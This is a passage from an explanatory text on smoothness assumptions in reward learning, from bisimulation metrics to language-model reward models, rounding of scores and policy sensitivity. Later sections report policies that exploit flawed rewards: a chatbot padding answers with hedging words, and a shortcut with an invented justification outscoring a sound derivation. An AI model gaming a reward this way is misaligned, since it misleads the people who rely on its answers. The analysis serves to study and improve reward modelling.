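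The metric also takes a lot of computation. By Le Lan and colleagues' figures, doubling the number of states multiplies the work by at least 32. They tested it on 100 random environments with 200 states each, where the learner knew the correct values of some states and copied them to their nearest neighbours. The metric performed poorly overall because it keeps two states apart whenever some sequence of actions would lead to different results, even if nobody would want to take those actions. For example, the robot's optimal total reward is 10 whether the cover is open or closed, since it can stay where it is, yet the two states are 99 apart. Keeping these states apart seems desirable for a robot next to a hatch. Metrics based directly on $Q^*$ did better at predicting $Q^*$, but computing them requires knowing even more of the answer in advance.

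Ferns and colleagues generalised the theory to continuous states in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012), and more recent extensions include *Expressivity of bisimulation pseudometrics over analytic state spaces* (2025) and *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026).

A learner could estimate the reward, compute the metric from that estimate, and use the metric to improve the estimate, but this would not escape the circularity if the first estimate came from the smooth model of the last two sections. That model predicted a reward of 1.10 over the hatch and 1 at the scored spots. These predictions make the distance between the floor and the hatch about 1 instead of 110, and the distance between the two starting states 0.9 instead of 99. The next estimate would therefore again treat driving into the open hatch as nearly the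 same as driving over a closed one.

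## Smoothness in the reward models of language systems

A chatbot's developers can't list everything that makes an answer good, so they train a neural network, called a reward model, on human comparisons. In each comparison, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers then train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

Let $r(x,y)$ be the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The usual model of a person's choice, named after Bradley and Terry, is

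$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}.$$

This is Chu and Ghahramani's preference model with a slightly different curve. A response that leads by 1 point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 points wins 95% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

A popular design, which Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, analyse, has two parts. A pretrained language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, called an embedding, and a small "score head" $g$ turns the embedding into a reward, so $r(x,y) = g(\phi(x,y))$. If $g$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$, then

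$$|r(x,y) - r(x,y')| \le L\,\|\phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y')\|.$$

The distance between embeddings acts as the metric, even if nobody chose a smoothness prior. Developers often train the embedding $\phi$ along with $g$. Training on the comparisons can then move the embeddings of two texts further apart, but only if the comparisons include the kind of difference that separates the two texts.

### Texts that share a point

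If two responses have the same embedding, they get the same score whatever the score head does. This is the language version of the robot with no sensor for the hatch cover. Dong and colleagues call the resulting error the embedding loss. Let $\bar p$ be the true probability that people prefer one response to another, and $\tilde p_\phi$ the average of this probability over all pairs with the same two embeddings. The reward model's loss, beyond the minimum that even perfect knowledge of $\bar p$ would leave, is

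$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde p_\phi \,\|\, p_r)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}},$$

where $p_r$ is the probability that the reward model predicts and $D$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two probabilities are.

Suppose one response tells a patient that two drugs are safe to take together and another says they are not. People choose the correct response 95% of the time. If both have the same embedding, the model has to predict 50%, and the embedding loss for this pair is 0.49. If one comparison in 1,000 is of this kind, the average loss rises by 0.0005, so separating the two responses would barely improve the training objective.

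A richer embedding separates more texts, but it can also expose disagreements that no single score can represent. In an example by Dong and colleagues, response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each with two-thirds of the choices, a cycle that no scores can reproduce. An embedding that merges responses 1 and 3 has an embedding loss of 0.057 per comparison and no agreement cost. One that separates all three has no embedding loss but an agreement cost of at least 0.057, so the extra detail doesn't reduce the total.

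In experiments on synthetic data and three sets of real preferences, an embedding of intermediate size often gave the lowest total excess loss. People largely agree about which of the two statements about the drugs is better, so this result is not a reason to merge them.

### Making new comparisons near old ones

Human comparisons are expensive, so Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, create more of them without writing any text. Their method, LENS, compresses each response's embedding from 4,096 numbers to 16, adds a little random noise, and expands the result into a new embedding. The new embedding keeps the original response's label, preferred or rejected.

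These inherited labels are correct only if the reward changes little over short distances. Tao and colleagues assume that the best reward function their score head can represent, $r^*$, is Hölder continuous:

$$|r^*(e_1) - r^*(e_2)| \le L_r\,\|e_1 - e_2\|^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is the Lipschitz condition. With $\alpha = 1/2$ and $L_r = 1$, two embeddings 0.01 apart can differ in reward by up to 0.1, ten times what a Lipschitz constant of 1 would allow. The reward can therefore be infinitely steep at a point, but it must still be continuous.

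The theorem also assumes that the network that expands the 16 numbers is Lipschitz with constant $L_g$, and that compressing and expanding an embedding moves it by at most $\varepsilon$. If the noise has length at most $t$, the new pair $(\hat e^+, \hat e^-)$ satisfies

$$r^*(\hat e^+) - r^*(\hat e^-) \ge r^*(e^+) - r^*(e^-) - 2L_r(L_g t + \varepsilon)^\alpha.$$

The label is certain to be right only if the right-hand side is positive. The Hölder condition also limits the original reward difference to $L_r\|e^+ - e^-\|^\alpha$, so certainty requires the original embeddings to be more than $2(L_g t + \varepsilon)$ apart, or even further apart if $\alpha < 1$.

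With 16 numbers and a noise variance of 0.01, the theorem's formula gives $t = 0.64$ at 95% confidence. The average squared reconstruction error was 0.83, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.9. If $L_g = 1$ and no error is larger than that distance, two responses must be at least 3.1 apart for the guarantee to cover them. Responses that differ only in the word "not" are likely to be among the closest pairs, so the guarantee is least likely to cover them.

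Tao and colleagues checked the labels with a reward model trained on 100,000 real comparisons. It ranked 93.9% of the synthetic pairs in the same order as the originals. But this model also scores embeddings, so it can't detect a mistake that arises because the embedding merges two different meanings.

A reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons chose the best of 16 chatbot responses, and a separate, well-trained reward model graded the choice. Expanding the training data eightfold raised the average grade from 1.43 to 2.20, compared with 1.93 for the best method that generates new text. For summaries, the grade rose from 0.78 to 1.48, compared with 1.23. Adding noise directly to the full embeddings achieved only 1.46 and 0.79, so the directions in which the new points lie matter a great deal.

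A second theorem is supposed to show that synthetic data help whenever there are more than 66 real comparisons. The proof reverses an inequality, and with the estimated constants its condition holds for *fewer* than 66. The bias from synthetic data shrinks more slowly than ordinary sampling error as the dataset grows, so it eventually dominates the bound. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the method helped in the experiments at every size from 100 to 50,000 comparisons.

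### Penalising changes from one step to the next

Smoothness can also apply to the successive parts of a single response. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, train a reward model that scores every step of a mathematical solution. The training target for each step combines its own reward with the discounted score of a later step, which pulls neighbouring scores together. To measure smoothness, they average a local version of the Lipschitz ratio over consecutive steps:

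$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|V(b_i) - V(a_i)|}{d(a_i,b_i)}.$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the earlier and later steps in the $i$-th of $N$ consecutive pairs, $V$ is the score, and $d$ compares the network's internal representations of the two steps. Zhang and colleagues say $d$ is the cosine similarity, but they presumably mean one minus the similarity, because similarity is highest when two steps are the same.

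The average ratio was 0.333 for an ordinary step-by-step model and 0.274 for TDRM. But a Lipschitz constant is a maximum, and a low average doesn't rule out large jumps. For example, if 99 steps have a ratio of 0.1 and one has a ratio of 17.5, the average is also 0.274.

The smoother model usually chose better among finished solutions. When it picked one of 1,024 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 58.4% in one setting and from 44.8% to 45.6% in another. With 128 solutions per problem, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 54.2% in the first setting but fell from 44.4% to 43.2% in the second.

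As a reward for training language models, it worked well only in combination with a program that checks the final answer. For the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 44.9% |
| Ordinary step-by-step model only | 45.6% |
| Smoothed model only | 27.5% |
| Answer check (80%) and smoothed model (20%) | 47.6% |

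Combining the answer check with the smoothed step-by-step model gave the highest average for all eight language models tested. However, Zhang and colleagues don't report results for the answer check combined with the ordinary step-by-step model, so the gain may come from scoring individual steps rather than from smoothness. When used as the only reward, the smoothed model did better than the ordinary one for three language models, worse for four and equally well for one.

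Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, smooths the scores from one token to the next, where a token is a word or part of a word. Standard training uses only the score after the last token, which leaves the earlier scores close to noise. Temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM) adds two penalties. If $r_k$ is the score after $k$ tokens and $K$ is the last token, they are proportional to

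$$\sum_k (r_{k-1} - r_k)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_k (r_k - r_K)^2.$$

Training treats the later score in each squared difference as a fixed target and adjusts only the earlier one, which determines what happens at a word like "not". Suppose two drugs are safe to take together, and a response that says so gets a final score of 1, while one that says "not safe" gets −2. If one in ten training responses continues "These drugs are" with "not", the best score after "These drugs are" is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-2) = 0.7$. When "not" appears, the score should drop to −2.

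The penalty allows this drop because its ideal solution is the expected final score given the text so far, and that expectation can change abruptly at an important word. If training adjusted both scores in each difference, the smoothness penalty would pull the score after "not" towards the midpoint between its neighbours, about −0.65.

A real network produces all these scores with the same parameters, so a strong penalty still has side-effects. Nikulkov acknowledges a trade-off between smoothness and accuracy at informative tokens. The penalty is uniform because the training data don't mark which tokens matter. The table shows what happened to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters when he used only the smoothness penalty:

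| Weight of the penalty | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, full responses | 92.6% | 92.4% | 91.9% | 91.5% | 87.3% |
| Correct choices, first halves only | 53.4% | 61.1% | 75.5% | 82.1% | 76.7% |

At the highest weight, the error rate on full responses rose from 7.4% to 12.7%. These averages don't show whether the extra errors occur at words like "not". With small weights on both penalties, the model chose correctly for 92.5% of full responses and 84.7% of first halves.

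In one illustration, a response lists the Fibonacci numbers but has 10 where 8 should be. The TCRM score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers afterwards, so the method can preserve at least some abrupt changes. Using the same model as both the reward and the estimate of future reward during chatbot training also reduced peak memory use by 27% with no loss of quality.

### Rounding scores into levels

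A smooth reward model can still give slightly different scores to equally good responses. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this oversensitivity. These small differences matter because common training methods subtract a group's average score from each response's score and often divide by the group's standard deviation. With both steps, if half the responses score 5.00 and half score 5.01, the rescaled scores are −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 0 and 10.

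Reward models can give equally good answers very different scores. Asked to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019, a chatbot could correctly answer Novak Djokovic (men's singles) or Robert Farah (men's doubles). One widely used reward model gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3, slightly below the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who didn't win anything there that year.

The proposed remedy is to round the scores into levels. The method scores each response several times while randomly switching off 2% of the network, which gives a rough standard deviation for each score. It then puts responses in the same level if every pair is likely to differ by less than a tolerance $\Delta$, and replaces each score with the rank of its level. With $\Delta = 10$, a required probability of 0.8 and standard deviations of 3, two scores 4 points apart can share a level because their probability of differing by less than $\Delta$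 is 0.92, but at 8 points apart it falls to 0.68 and they can't.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested this on "Ties", a part of the benchmark RewardBench 2 in which each question can have several correct answers and has at least three wrong ones. They treated two scores as equal if they differed by no more than 10% of the spread for that question. Each cell shows the result before and after rounding:

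| Reward model | Right answer beats wrong one | Equally good or bad answers tie | Every right answer beats every wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.0% → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 88.2% → 67.7% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 83.3% → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 68.6% → 36.3% |

The first two columns support the claim that the downside is modest for the Skywork models, but not for GRM. The last column shows that rounding often ties at least one wrong answer with a right one. The paper's theory avoids this problem by assuming that the noise in each score is less than half the gap between adjacent levels of quality, so the raw scores already rank every good response above every bad one. This assumption is false if a reward model fails to account for the word "not", and rounding can then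 turn a small but correct difference into a tie.

Rounding did help during chatbot training. In one experiment, 20% of the comparisons used to train the reward model favoured hedging words such as "possibly". A chatbot trained on the raw scores filled its answers with these words and became worse at following instructions. Rounding largely prevented both effects. With four existing reward models, rounding improved 10 of 24 results by more than one standard deviation, and Viswanathan and colleagues count the other 14 as unchanged. One of those 14 fell from 51.6% to 33.4% on average because a run collapsed, but the runs varied too much for the drop to count as significant.

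### Testing a single word and a paraphrase

Ties measures whether equally good answers get equal scores, but the answers state different facts rather than paraphrasing each other. It also doesn't isolate wrong answers that differ from a right one by a single word. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because it can barely change when a reward model fails on such cases. If 1% of the comparisons in a benchmark depend on a negation, a model that guesses on these and is right on 93% of the rest has an overall accuracy of 92.6%.

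A direct test would start with a correct response and make two separate edits. One adds or removes a "not", which reverses the meaning, and the other rewords the whole sentence without changing the meaning. The score should change a lot after the negation and hardly at all after the paraphrase. The test needs both edits because a model that gives every text the same score passes the paraphrase test, and a model whose score changes a lot with any rewording can often pass the negation test.

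Measuring the distances between embeddings would show whether smoothness can help. Suppose adding "not" moves the embedding by 0.1 and should lower the reward by 4 points, while a paraphrase moves it by 0.5. The Lipschitz constant $L$ must then be at least 40, which allows the paraphrase to change the reward by 20 points. As with the wrong metrics of the last section, no choice of $L$ fixes this. The network has to move the opposite statements farther apart or the paraphrases closer together.

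### A small change in reward, a large change in behaviour

Even an almost perfect reward model doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses how the optimal policy depends on the reward. A small change in the reward changes the optimal value of each action only slightly, with the same factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ as in the planning bound for the hatch, but it can change which action is best.

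Suppose two responses both have a reward of 1, so always writing the first is an optimal policy. If the reward of the second rises by a millionth of a point, the only optimal policy is to always write the second. This switch loses nothing under the original reward, but it matters if the responses differ in some way that the reward leaves out. Xu gives the example of a reward that checks only the final answer to a problem, so a sound derivation and a shortcut with an invented justification get the same reward. A slight penalty for length could then favour the shortcut. Designers can also use such tie-breakers deliberately, for example to favour a required format.

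This kind of tie arises when a reward model fails to distinguish "safe" from "not safe", or when rewards are deliberately rounded. Xu proves that an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being random, makes the policy change smoothly with the reward. For a single choice, the probability of each response is then proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the weight of the bonus. With $\tau = 0.1$, adding a millionth of a point to a response's reward changes a 50% probability by only 0.00025 percentage points. However, when one of two responses is 0.1 points worse, the chatbot still writes it 27% of the time.

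Xu assumes that the sets of states and actions are compact (for positions on a floor, this means bounded and including their edges), that transitions vary continuously, and that the reward is continuous. The last assumption excludes rewards that jump at a safety boundary. Suppose a robot's reward rises steadily as it approaches a hatch but drops to −10 exactly at the edge. For any safe position, another one slightly closer to the edge is better, so no optimal position exists.

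Unlike a continuous space, the set of text responses up to a given length is finite. If all the responses have different embeddings, every reward function on them is continuous, even one that gives very different rewards to two responses that differ only by the word "not". If two responses share an embedding, continuity with respect to embedding distance forces their rewards to be equal, which rules out the true reward function whenever the two have opposite meanings.
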